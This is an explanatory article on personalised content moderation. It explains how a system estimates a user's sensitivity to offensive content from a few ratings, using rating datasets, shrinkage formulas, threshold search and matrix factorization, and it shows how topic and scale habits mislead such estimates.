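# Inferring what a user finds offensive from a few ratings, and when the inference misleads

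## What is being inferred, and from what data

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and chatbot answers people see. Most online services make the same decision for everyone, using a written rule or a trained classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) to mark a comment as acceptable or not. Personalised moderation makes the decision depend on the reader. A filter, feed or chat assistant that works this way needs to estimate how readily each person takes offence, usually from only a few ratings or a few occasions on which the person hid or reported something.

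People can disagree sharply about whether language is offensive. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey in which five people rated a Twitter reply that called its target "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic". Two found it very toxic, one moderately toxic, one slightly toxic, and one not toxic at all. We will call one of the two who found it very toxic Ana, and the one who found it not toxic at all Ben. The rest of the example is invented. Ana and Ben both rate the same four additional comments on a scale from 0, "not at all toxic", to 4, "extremely toxic". Starting with the Twitter reply, Ana's five ratings are 3, 2, 0, 3 and 1, and Ben's are 0, 1, 0, 2 and 0.

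Ana's ratings of the five comments average 1.8 and Ben's average 0.6, so a system can safely record that Ana rated these comments higher. Almost any other conclusion needs more information. If other people average 1.7 on the same comments, Ana is typical and Ben is unusually tolerant, but if they average 0.6, Ben is typical. Ana's average may be higher because two of the comments touch on a subject that matters to her, or because she gives high ratings to everything. The system also can't tell from these ten ratings which comments either of them would want hidden.

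### The quantities involved

Sensitivity here means how readily a person finds content offensive, compared with other people judging the same content. Item offensiveness means how offensive people find a piece of content on average. The two are easy to confuse in raw ratings. Someone who has rated only slurs will have a higher average rating than someone who has rated only football talk, even if they would agree about every comment. Comparing people's ratings of the same items removes that problem and gives rating severity, which is how high a person's ratings are relative to other people's. Severity is not quite the same as sensitivity because it also reflects how the person uses the rating scale.

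A hiding threshold is the level of offensiveness above which a person wants content hidden. Two people can agree that a comment is vile but differ about whether they want to see it. Kumar and colleagues therefore asked participants how toxic they personally found each comment, then asked separately whether they would want to see that type of comment. Participants did not want to see 37% of the comments they rated at least slightly toxic. The researchers also asked whether each comment should be allowed online. About 30% of participants would not have removed any, and about a tenth of that group had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic". A system that learns only from offensiveness ratings still has to determine or assume each person's threshold.

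A profile is whatever a system stores to represent one person's sensitivity. It can be a single number, a set of thresholds, a vector (a list of numbers that a model has learned), the past ratings themselves or a written description. Cold start is when the system must predict for a person who has given few or no ratings. Systems can draw on two kinds of data. Explicit feedback is judgments that someone asks the person for, such as ratings. Implicit feedback is behaviour, such as hiding or reporting a post, from which a system guesses a judgment. The large public datasets contain explicit feedback, nearly all of it from paid raters.

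### From majority labels to individual raters

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) recounts that early methods assumed each text had one correct label and treated disagreement as error. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates the hidden correct label together with each rater's error rates. It would explain the difference between Ana and Ben by treating Ben as a rater who misses toxic comments.

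Early evidence against this view came from Wikipedia. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had at least ten crowd workers judge each of 115,737 discussion comments for personal attacks. The dataset is now usually known as Wikipedia Detox. Workers ticked a type of attack or "not an attack", so the scale is in effect yes or no. Most comments did not get a unanimous verdict. The team trained classifiers on either the majority verdict or the share of workers who saw an attack. Training on the share worked better, even at predicting the majority verdict. It raised the best model's AUC (the chance, in percent, that the model ranks a random attack above a random harmless comment) from 95.9 to 96.6.

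The Wikipedia collection is less helpful for studying individuals. The team tried several wordings of the question and kept the one that produced the most agreement. It also dropped workers who got fewer than 70% of a set of test questions right, though this was only about 2% of them. Both steps are sensible when the aim is a consensus, but they remove some of the disagreement that a personal filter would need to learn.

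Work on predicting individual raters increased around 2021. Kanclerz, Figas and colleagues (2021), in *Controversy and Conformity*, built personalised detectors of aggressive text, found that they helped most on controversial content, and proposed using them to tailor filtering to each person. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, modelled every labeller in a dataset separately, so that a developer could choose whose predicted votes should count. Jigsaw, a Google unit that runs a widely used toxicity classifier called Perspective, had released a browser extension, Tune, that let readers set their own cut-off on the classifier's score. An inferred profile is meant to make that kind of adjustment for the reader.

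The argument for either, as Moscato, Hu and colleagues (2025) put it in *Personalization up to a Point*, is that any platform-wide decision will go against what some users want. They also warn that a model fitted to very tolerant people can let through hate speech that European law forbids.

### The rating collections

Many of the individual ratings that researchers have used to study this question come from three collections. The table gives their sizes. Where the publishers give only totals, the averages come from dividing those totals.

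| Collection | Texts | People | Ratings per text | Texts per person | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 107,620 comments | 17,280 | 5 | 20 per survey, 31 on average | 0 to 4 |
| Measuring Hate Speech, full | 50,070 comments | 11,143 | 4 by design | 26 by design | ten graded questions |
| Measuring Hate Speech, public release | 39,565 comments | 7,912 | about 3.4 | about 17 | ten graded questions |
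| DICES-990 | 990 conversations | 173 | 60 to 70 | about 417 | no, unsure, yes |
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 123 | 123 | 350 | no, unsure, yes |

The Kumar data come from US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each survey paid one dollar and took a median of 13 minutes. The comments came from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and the team used Perspective scores to oversample the range where raters in a pilot had agreed least. All five raters gave the same answer for only 15% of comments. The team asked about "toxic" comments because people in another pilot had read "offensive" more narrowly, so even these ratings measure something close to offensiveness rather than offensiveness itself.

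Papers that use these data report either 20 or 31 texts per person. Each survey contained 20 comments, and the same five people rated all of them. Moscato and colleagues report the average of 31, which follows from the totals. The 107,620 comments received five ratings each, and dividing those 538,100 ratings by 17,280 people gives 31.1. The average is probably above 20 because some people took the survey more than once. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, counted between 20 and 120 ratings each for 5,002 of these people, and 120 ratings equal six surveys. Moscato and colleagues also had to discard cases in which one person had labelled the same text several times. The mean in the sample of 5,002 was only 22.35, which suggests that most of those people did a single survey. It is unclear why this is so far below 31.

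The Measuring Hate Speech dataset, from *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020), is better designed for comparing people than the Kumar data. Every rater got 20 ordinary comments from YouTube, Twitter or Reddit and six from a shared reference set, spanning the range from supportive messages to calls for genocide. The overlaps in what people rated link all the raters into one network, so two people can be compared on the same scale even if they rated few of the same comments. In the Kumar data, one survey allows a direct comparison with only four other people.

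*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) lists the ten questions in the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, which cover such things as insult, humiliation and violence. Most later work uses the smaller public version. It has 135,556 rows, each with one person's rating of one comment, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*. Kennedy and colleagues removed raters whose answers fitted their statistical model badly. Some of those people will have been careless, and some may just have had unusual views.

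*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset with few texts but very many ratings of each. The texts are conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply on 16 or 24 safety questions. A single "yes" makes the overall verdict "unsafe". Since the questions cover misinformation and political endorsement as well as hateful content, "unsafe" is broader than "offensive". Raters of the larger set live in India and the United States, while raters of the smaller set, DICES-350, all live in the United States. Quality checks cut the 123 raters of DICES-350 to 104, partly by removing people who gave every conversation the same label, as someone who is offended by nothing would also do.

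Unlike all these raters, ordinary users are not paid to read to the end, and they see a comment inside a thread, sometimes aimed at someone they know. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this context may change reactions. Ordinary users also see offensive material far less often. In the random part of the Wikipedia collection, 0.9% of comments were attacks, whereas nearly half of the Kumar comments have a median rating of "slightly toxic" or worse. A person who reacted to five random Wikipedia comments would have about a 96% chance of seeing no attacks. Five survey ratings on well-chosen comments therefore carry much more information than five reactions in everyday browsing.

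### How to tell whether a profile helps

Researchers usually test the system on held-out ratings, which are real ratings they keep from it and use only to check its predictions. They compare its accuracy with that of a model that uses only the text and so predicts the same rating for every user. Most of what either model gets right comes from how offensive the item is to people in general, since some content, such as a threat of violence, upsets nearly everyone. The difference in accuracy between the two models shows how much knowledge of the person adds.

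Suppose that Ana has rated five more comments, and that a system with a profile of her has learned to predict higher ratings.

| Held-out comment | Ana's rating | Text-only prediction | Prediction with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and rating. The text-only errors are 2, 0, 0, 1 and 0, and the errors with the profile are 1, 0, 2, 0 and 0. Both sets average 0.6, so by this measure the profile does not improve the predictions overall.

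F1 gives another answer. It needs a yes-or-no label, so count ratings of 2 and above as toxic, which makes comments 1, 2 and 4 toxic for Ana. Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are toxic for her, recall is the share of her toxic comments that the model flags, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The text-only model flags only comment 2, so its precision is 1, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.50. With the profile, the system flags comments 1 to 4, so precision drops to 3/4, but recall rises to 1 and F1 to 0.86. Many papers report macro F1, the plain average of the F1 for "toxic" and the F1 for "not toxic". In this example, adding the profile raises macro F1 from 0.58 to 0.76.

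Both measures are correct. The profile catches two comments that the text-only model missed but wrongly flags a harmless one, and that one large error adds as much to the mean absolute error as the two corrections remove. For a filter that can only show or hide comments, F1 is closer to what the user notices, but it doesn't account for whether Ana minds a wrongly hidden comment more than a nasty one that gets through.

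F1 also depends on where researchers put the cut-off. Orlikowski and colleagues count Kumar ratings of 2 and above as toxic, while Moscato and colleagues count everything above 0, so their scores are not comparable even though the ratings come from the same survey. Orlikowski and colleagues report 70% of ratings as toxic, compared with about 47% for Moscato and colleagues, even though their rule is stricter. The 70% is probably the non-toxic share with the labels swapped, which would leave macro F1 unchanged. Scores within one paper can still be compared. Moscato and colleagues get a macro F1 of 0.690 from a model trained on majority votes and 0.746 from a personalised one, a gain of 0.056.

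### Known people and new people

How a test selects raters and divides their ratings matters at least as much as the measure it uses. In *Multi-Modal Personalized Hate Speech Analysis using Differential Dataset Cartography*, Kocoń, Baran and Kanclerz took the public version of Measuring Hate Speech and kept only raters with 20 or more ratings (about 2,300 of the 7,912, estimated from their reported averages). They split each person's ratings 6:2:2 between training, choosing the best model and the final test, which averaged 12.6, 4.2 and 4.7 ratings per person. On the hate speech question, the best personalised model reached a macro F1 of 59.9 out of 100, against 52.9 for the text-only model.

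That is a known-person test, because the texts are new to the person's profile but the model has already learned from the same person. This kind of split does not by itself prevent a test comment from appearing in training with someone else's rating. Orlikowski and colleagues and Moscato and colleagues prevent this by testing on comments that are absent from the training data. They still have to test on known people, because their models contain a separate output layer for every rater. A new user has no such layer, so the model cannot make a personal prediction for them.

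In a new-person test, researchers keep some people out of training, then give the finished system a few ratings from each of them, say five, and have it predict the rest. If the system gets no ratings, the test measures pure cold start. A real service is in this position with a new user, and a good result on a known-person test does not show how well the service will do there. The models of Kocoń and colleagues had more than twice as many ratings per person as Ana has given, and training had adjusted them to those same people. Kocoń and colleagues note that a model in use needs at least a minimum of information about each user.

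The Kumar data include enough people to run such a test on thousands, but for a person who took one survey, only 15 ratings are left to predict once the system has used five. DICES-350 leaves 345 per person, enough to tell how well five ratings predict the rest for that individual, but it covers only 104 people.

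## How a sensitivity level is estimated from a handful of ratings

A service with five ratings from a new user must use them to predict how that person would rate everything else they might see. The usual methods come from recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Many of these methods were developed during the Netflix Prize, a competition that began in 2006 to predict film ratings, using more than 100 million ratings by about 480,000 customers. The most successful entries started from a very simple model of a rating.

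### A rating as a sum

The model treats every rating as a sum of four parts:

rating = overall average + item offensiveness + the person's sensitivity + residual

Item offensiveness here means how far a comment's average rating lies above or below the overall average. Sensitivity is how far a person's ratings tend to lie above or below other people's ratings of the same comments. The residual is what remains of a rating after accounting for the overall average, item offensiveness and sensitivity. In a film example from *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009), films average 3.7 stars, people rate *Titanic* 0.5 above that, and Joe tends to rate 0.3 below other people, so his predicted rating for *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

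Suppose that many other people have rated the five comments that Ana and Ben rated.

| Comment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's average | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Ana's rating | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Ana's difference | +1.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 | +1.0 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Ben's rating | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ben's difference | −1.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

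Each difference is the person's sensitivity plus a residual, so the mean difference is a natural first estimate of sensitivity, although strictly it measures how severely the person rates.

The model needs both the personal term and the item term. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) fitted an offset for every person and every comment in four collections of harmful-language ratings, including the Kumar data. The comments' offsets account for people having rated different comments. Without the people's offsets, twenty ratings by one strict person would count as twenty independent pieces of evidence about people of the same age or religion. A system usually has to estimate both sets of offsets from the same ratings. *Latent Geometry of Taste* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, still starts from this model and alternates between updating the personal terms and the item terms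 until they settle.

A plain sum can predict impossible ratings, such as 4.3 on a scale that ends at 4. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, avoid this with a many-facet Rasch model, which adds up similar terms on a log-odds scale (the logarithm of the chance of one answer divided by the chance of the next lower one). They applied it to the Measuring Hate Speech questions. On a yes-or-no question, a person whose sensitivity adds 1 to the log-odds would flag a comment with 73% probability where an average person would do so with 50%. For a comment that an average person would flag 5% of the time, the same sensitivity raises the figure only to about 13%, and for one at 95%, to 98%. Differences between people therefore matter most for borderline content. (In Sachdeva and Boudol's version the sign is reversed, so that a "severe" rater is one who rarely calls anything hateful.)

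### Shrinking the estimate

Ana's five ratings averaged 0.6 points above other people's. How much of that gap to attribute to her sensitivity depends on how much sensitivity varies between people and how erratic single ratings are. In the example that follows, the variance of sensitivity across people is 0.25, so a typical person is about half a point from the average, and the residual variance is 1.0. The variance of different people's ratings of one comment is the sum of the two, 1.25. That total is realistic, since Kumar and colleagues found a median variance of 0.8 among the five raters of a comment, and 1.3 for comments rated at least "slightly toxic". The split into 0.25 and 1.0 is an assumption.

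The mean difference over n ratings equals the person's sensitivity plus the average of n residuals. If the residuals are independent, their average has a variance of (residual variance / n). Now let the system multiply the mean difference by some weight w between 0 and 1. A small w throws away part of the real sensitivity, and a large w keeps more of the noise. The expected squared error is

(1 − w)² × sensitivity variance + w² × residual variance / n

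Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

w = n / (n + residual variance / sensitivity variance)

Here the ratio of the variances is 4, so w = n / (n + 4). The weight is 0.2 after one rating, 0.5 after four, 0.56 after five and 0.83 after twenty. This weighting, called shrinkage, pulls an estimate based on little data towards the population average, which is zero on this scale. Ana's estimate becomes 0.6 × 0.56 = 0.33 and Ben's becomes −0.33. Their ratings were 1.2 points apart on average, but the system should predict a gap of only about 0.67 on the next comment.

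In educational testing, this weight is called reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) set out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, gives the reliability of a test made k times as long as kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the reliability of the original. One rating has a reliability of 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, and five have a reliability of 0.56, which most exam boards would consider too low for a test.

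The shrunken estimate is still very uncertain. After five ratings, the remaining variance in a person's sensitivity is 0.25 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.11, or a standard deviation of 0.33. If sensitivities and residuals are normally distributed, there is an 84% chance that Ana is more sensitive than average and a 92% chance that she is more sensitive than Ben. The ratings can therefore be used fairly reliably to tell who is more sensitive, but much less reliably to estimate the size of the difference.

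*Improved Neighborhood-based Collaborative Filtering* (Bell and Koren, 2007) derives the same formula by Bayesian reasoning, then replaces the variance ratio with a constant tuned on held-out ratings. *Advances in Collaborative Filtering* (Koren and Bell) gives 10 as a typical value for Netflix users. With that constant, five ratings get a weight of only 0.33. The other Netflix figures imply a ratio closer to 6, since users' offsets had a standard deviation of 0.41 and the model's typical error was about 0.98.

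One possible reason is that residuals are not independent. Koren (2009) noticed in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* that a user's ratings from a single day tend to cluster around one value, perhaps because of mood or because one rating influences the next. Letting each user's level drift gradually lowered the prediction error from 0.977 to 0.973, and adding a separate offset for each day lowered it further to 0.961. If the same is true of offensiveness, five ratings collected in one sitting at sign-up are less informative than five given on different days, and the formula above will give them too much weight.

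Two other errors come from the people used for comparison. Someone who took one Kumar survey can be compared directly with only four other people. In the worked example, the average sensitivity of four random people has a standard deviation of 0.25, half that of individuals, and having all five people rate more comments does not reduce this error. The second error arises when a service uses paid raters to set the average. After five ratings, that average still has 44% of the weight in the estimate. If the service's own users would rate comments 0.3 lower than the paid raters did, their estimates after five ratings will be 0.13 too high on average.

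### Why predictions improve only modestly

A good estimate of Ana's sensitivity does not make her next rating easy to predict. Root-mean-square error, or RMSE, is the square root of the average squared error, so it penalises large misses more than mean absolute error does. If the system knows each comment's average offensiveness exactly, then

RMSE = √(residual variance + (1 − w) × sensitivity variance)

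| Ratings from the person | Weight w | Remaining variance in sensitivity | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 1.02 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Five ratings provide just over half of the gain that would come from knowing a person's sensitivity perfectly, but even the full gain is small. Differences in sensitivity account for a fifth of the squared error, so removing them would reduce the RMSE, which is the square root of the mean squared error, by 11%. To halve the RMSE, they would have to account for three quarters of the squared error. Even with perfect knowledge of a person's sensitivity, predictions would be off by more than a full point on about a third of comments.

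The limit of 1.0 applies to any system that stores only a sensitivity level. Part of the residual may be a stable reaction to particular subjects, which a richer profile could learn. Another part is inconsistency, such as Ana rating the same comment 1 today and 2 next week, which no profile can predict.

The gain was similar in the Netflix ratings. Bell and Koren got an RMSE of 1.130 by predicting the overall mean for every film. Adding each film's average lowered it to 1.053, and adding each user's level lowered it to 0.984, a further improvement of 6.5%. These users had rated 208 films on average, though the test contained a larger share of ratings from people who rate little. They were ordinary customers rather than paid raters, but they had mostly chosen to watch the films they rated, so the 6.5% is only a rough guide to the likely gain in a filter for offensive content.

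The relative gain may well be smaller for such a filter, because it also has to predict from the text how offensive each new post is. If those predictions add 0.5 to the error variance in the worked example, knowing a person's exact sensitivity reduces RMSE by 7% instead of 11%.

An average over all users also doesn't show that a profile helps some users much more than others. For someone whose sensitivity is 1.0, two standard deviations above the mean, a profile based on five ratings reduces the RMSE from 1.41 to 1.12 on average. For someone of exactly average sensitivity, it raises the RMSE slightly, from 1.00 to 1.03, because some of the noise in the ratings moves the estimate away from the true value. A small average improvement can therefore be worth having if the aim is to help the people whom a single standard fits worst.

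### Finding a threshold from yes-or-no answers

A sensitivity estimate can be turned into a cut-off for hiding comments. If the system hides whatever it predicts Ana would rate 2 or higher, her estimated sensitivity of 0.33 means hiding comments with an average rating of 1.67 or higher. This assumes that she wants comments hidden once she would rate them 2. Many filters collect no ratings, only a record of whether the user hid each comment or left it alone. Those choices can locate her hiding threshold directly, as long as the system has a rough estimate of how offensive each comment is.

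Suppose Ana wants everything above 1.6 hidden and always answers accordingly. If she keeps comments at 0.8 and 1.2 and hides comments at 2.3 and 3.0, her answers show that her threshold is between 1.2, the worst comment she kept, and 2.3, the mildest one she hid. Her answers at 0.8 and 3.0 don't narrow that range.

If she sees five mild comments, the worst of them at 0.5, and keeps them all, her choices show only that her threshold is above 0.5. Ben would make the same choices, and so would someone who never wants anything hidden. A system that started by treating every threshold from 0 to 4 as equally likely would raise its estimate only from 2.0 to 2.25. Most people's records from everyday browsing will look like this because offensive comments are rare in everyday browsing.

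Mild comments reveal little about a person's sensitivity, and test theory provides a way to calculate how little. Peh and colleagues give the formula for a comment's information, meaning how much one answer narrows the estimate of a person's sensitivity. In the simplest model, it equals P × (1 − P), where P is the chance that the person flags the comment. Information is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.05 when P is 5%, so one borderline comment gives about as much information as five that the person would almost certainly keep.

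If answers are free of noise, a system that can choose its comments does best by always asking about the middle of the remaining range, so that each answer halves it. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) gives the general rule that finding one position among n takes log₂ n questions. Five questions can therefore locate Ana's threshold within one of 32 equal slices of the scale, each 0.125 wide. The table shows such a search, followed by one in which she gets the first answer wrong.

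| Question | Comment shown | Answer | Range left | Comment shown after a first mistake | Answer | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | hide | 0 to 2 | 2.0 | keep (mistake) | 2 to 4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | keep | 1 to 2 | 3.0 | hide | 2 to 3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | keep | 1.5 to 2 | 2.5 | hide | 2 to 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.75 | hide | 1.5 to 1.75 | 2.25 | hide | 2 to 2.25 |
| 5 | 1.625 | hide | 1.5 to 1.625 | 2.125 | hide | 2 to 2.125 |

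In the second search, the four correct answers after the mistake cannot correct it. They move the estimate as close to the true threshold as the remaining range allows, and it stops at about 2.0. The final range is as narrow as in the first search, so the system is equally confident in the wrong estimate. In general, the error is roughly the distance between the threshold and the comment the person misjudged. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in five answers is 41%.

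The remedy is to avoid ruling out any range completely. *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (Frazier, Henderson and Waeber, 2016) describes a method that keeps a probability for every possible threshold. Each question is about the median of that distribution, and the answer raises the probabilities on the side it supports and lowers those on the other. If answers are right 90% of the time, the method multiplies the probabilities on the supported side by 1.8 and those on the other side by 0.2.

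After Ana's mistaken first answer, this method gives a 10% chance that her threshold is below 2. It next picks a comment at 2.89, and the chance rises to 18% when she hides it. Her next two answers, about comments at 2.40 and 2.12, raise it to 32% and then 58%. The fifth comment is at 1.71, so the search is back in the correct half of the scale.

This protection requires more questions. When each answer is wrong with probability p, a search needs about log₂ n / (1 − H(p)) questions, according to *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022), where

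H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For 32 slices, the formula gives 5 questions with perfect answers, about 9 with 10% errors, 18 with 20% and 172 with 40%. It is accurate only for long searches, but it shows how steeply the number of questions rises as the error rate approaches 50%.

Answers become nearly random when a comment is very close to the threshold. Frazier and colleagues ask at the same point repeatedly until one answer is clearly ahead. That works for a noisy instrument, but Ana would remember her earlier answer, so a filter would have to use different comments of about the same offensiveness. Gretta and Price instead accept any position close enough to the target. This suits a filter better, because a wrong choice matters little to a person who is nearly indifferent about the comment.

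### From one number to a vector

Ana may be relaxed about swearing and upset by attacks on religious groups. A single level averages the two. Matrix factorization extends the additive model to cover such differences by giving every person and every item a short list of numbers, one for each of several hidden factors:

predicted rating = overall average + item offensiveness + sensitivity + (q₁ × p₁ + q₂ × p₂ + …)

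The q values describe how much of each factor the item has, and the p values describe how strongly the person reacts to it. Suppose the first factor tracks swearing, the second tracks attacks on groups, and Ana's vector is (−0.2, 0.9). For a comment full of swearing, with the vector (0.8, 0.1), the extra term is −0.16 + 0.09 = −0.07, which hardly matters. For an attack on a group, with the vector (0.1, 1.0), it is −0.02 + 0.90 = 0.88, almost a full point on the scale.

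The ratings form a large table, with a row for each person and a column for each item, and most cells are empty. A program searches for the vectors that best reproduce the filled cells, with a penalty on large values, so nobody has to name the factors. Koren and colleagues put the usual number of factors at 20 to 100. Some factors found in film ratings had an obvious meaning, such as comedy versus drama, and others had none.

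For a new user, the system can hold the item vectors fixed and fit only that person's vector. The penalty shrinks that vector toward zero. If there is one factor and every item has a value of 1 on it, the fitted number is the sum of the person's differences divided by (n + a constant), which is the estimate derived above. A person with no ratings gets a vector of zeros, and so the same predictions as an average user. To improve predictions for such people, Koren and colleagues suggest adding vectors for known attributes such as age, or for items the person has bought or browsed.

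Estimating a vector takes more ratings than estimating a level because every rating bears on the level, while the evidence about the factors is divided among them. With 20 factors and five ratings, infinitely many vectors fit the ratings perfectly, and the penalty selects the smallest. Suppose that a quarter of the residual variance in the worked example comes from stable reactions to ten kinds of content, and that each comment belongs to one kind. For each kind, the reaction variance is 0.25 and the remaining noise variance is 0.75, so the ratio of noise to reaction variance is 3. Twenty ratings give the person's general level a weight of 0.83. Spread evenly, they provide only two ratings of each kind, so even if the general level is already known, each reaction gets a weight of 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. Reaching 0.83 would take 15 ratings of each kind, or 150 in all. Modeling these reactions would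 lower the minimum possible error from 1.0 to 0.87.

Netflix had enough ratings per person for a model of users' finer preferences to improve predictions somewhat. On the competition's test ratings, Koren and Bell report an RMSE of 0.980 for the additive model and 0.914 with ten factors. Using 200 factors lowered it only to 0.901. They found that changes over time in these finer preferences were the hardest effects to capture, because the preferences are weaker than a user's general level and are spread over many factors.

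A film collects thousands of ratings, from which a system can learn its vector, but a new comment has none, so Gordon and colleagues use a language model to compute the comment's vector from its text. Their system combines this with a learned vector of 32 numbers for the person and vectors for the groups the person belongs to, and a neural network turns the combination into a predicted rating. They trained it on the Kumar data, in which most people gave fewer ratings than their vector has numbers, so much of what the system predicts about an individual must come from patterns learned from other people. Gordon and colleagues also point out that adding a single offset per person to an ordinary toxicity classifier makes its predictions for individuals far more accurate. When a system has only five ratings from a person, it is reasonable to start with that offset and add dimensions as more ratings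 arrive.

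## What a few ratings cannot separate: topic, scale habits and selective exposure

Random noise in a person's ratings averages out as the ratings accumulate, and shrinkage limits its effect until then. Other errors remain however many ratings the system collects, because a correct profile and a wrong one fit the ratings equally well. For example, Ana's five comments may all concern a subject she cares about. She may give a 3 where other people with the same reaction give a 2. Or a filter may already have removed the posts she would have tolerated.

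### Five comments on one topic

A topic effect is a person's extra sensitivity or tolerance on one subject, beyond their general sensitivity. As in the earlier example with ten kinds of content, let topic effects account for 0.25 of the residual variance of 1.0, which leaves 0.75 for everything else. General sensitivity also has a variance of 0.25. If all n ratings are on one topic, the person's mean difference from other people is

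sensitivity + topic effect + average of n remainders

More ratings shrink the last term but not the topic effect, which is the same in every rating. The best weight for estimating general sensitivity is its variance divided by the variance of the mean difference:

w = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.75 / n) = n / (2n + 3)

If every rating is on a different topic, the topic effects average out as well, and the weight is n / (n + 4), as before.

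| Ratings | Weight, all on one topic | Weight, each on a different topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.96 |

The weight given to ratings on a single topic cannot exceed 0.5, so five ratings on five topics are better evidence of general sensitivity than a thousand ratings on one topic.

A system that ignores topics uses the weight n / (n + 4) in both cases. With single-topic ratings, its expected squared error falls from 0.25 with no ratings to 0.17 after four or five, then rises to 0.21 after twenty. As ratings accumulate, the error returns to 0.25, because the weight approaches 1 and the system counts the whole topic effect as sensitivity. The profile is then no better than assuming the person is average, but the system treats it as almost certain.

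Ana's ratings of five comments averaged 0.6 above other people's. If all five comments attacked religious groups, the best guess is that 0.23 of this comes from her general sensitivity and 0.23 from her sensitivity to the topic, since the two vary equally across people. The system should then predict a rating 0.46 above average for another attack on a religious group and 0.23 above average for a comment about football. The usual formula predicts 0.33 above average for both. Testing it on held-out ratings from the same topic would not reveal that its prediction for football is too high.

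Now suppose that only comments 1 and 4 attack religious groups, and the other three are on different topics. Ana's differences average 1.1 on comments 1 and 4 and 0.27 on the rest. With the assumed variances, the estimates are 0.30 for her general sensitivity and 0.32 for the topic effect, which has a standard deviation of 0.41. Despite the gap between the averages, there is about one chance in five that she is no more sensitive about religion than about other things.

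For people with longer histories, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a way to check whether a person's ratings depend on topic at all. It compares the variance of one rater's ratings within a harm theme with the variance in random sets of the same size from that rater's whole history. Because the comparison is within one person, scale habits largely cancel out. Five ratings are too few for this check. Ana gave both religious comments a 3, but a random pair of her five ratings would match one time in ten. Even a perfectly consistent person would give scattered ratings within a theme that mixes mild and extreme items.

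The remainder of 0.75 is also a mixture. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a person's stable reading of an item from general rating tendencies and from momentary lapses. In one of its examples, two people both consider sarcasm offensive, but one regularly fails to notice it. Ben's low ratings could have the same cause, in which case he is less tolerant than they suggest. Separating a stable reading from a lapse requires the same person to judge the same item again, and a single pass through five comments includes no repeats.

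Choosing comments from five different topics gives the best estimate of Ana's general sensitivity but reveals little about any one topic. Inference is harder with ordinary users because they choose what they read. Researchers assign paid raters a mixture of comments, but the early reactions of someone who reads two football forums and a local news page will all be to comments on two or three subjects.

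### Same reaction, different numbers

A scale habit is a person's way of using a rating scale regardless of the content. Some people give high numbers, some give low ones, some avoid the ends of the scale, and some use only the ends. Two new people, Cara and Dan, show how scale habits mislead a system. Cara has the same hiding threshold as Ana but gives lower ratings. Dan gives the same ratings as Ana but would not hide any of the five comments. The system shrinks each person's mean difference as before, then hides any comment it predicts the person would rate 2 or higher. The last column shows the resulting cut-off as a value of other people's average rating.

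| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Wants hidden | System's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's average | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | | |
| Ana | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 and 4 | 1.67 |
| Cara | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 and 4 | 2.11 |
| Dan | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 | none | 1.67 |

Ana's cut-off is right. Cara's leaves up both comments she wants hidden, and Dan's hides two he would keep. Another fifty ratings from each person would move Cara's and Dan's cut-offs further from what they want, because the system would shrink the misleading differences less.

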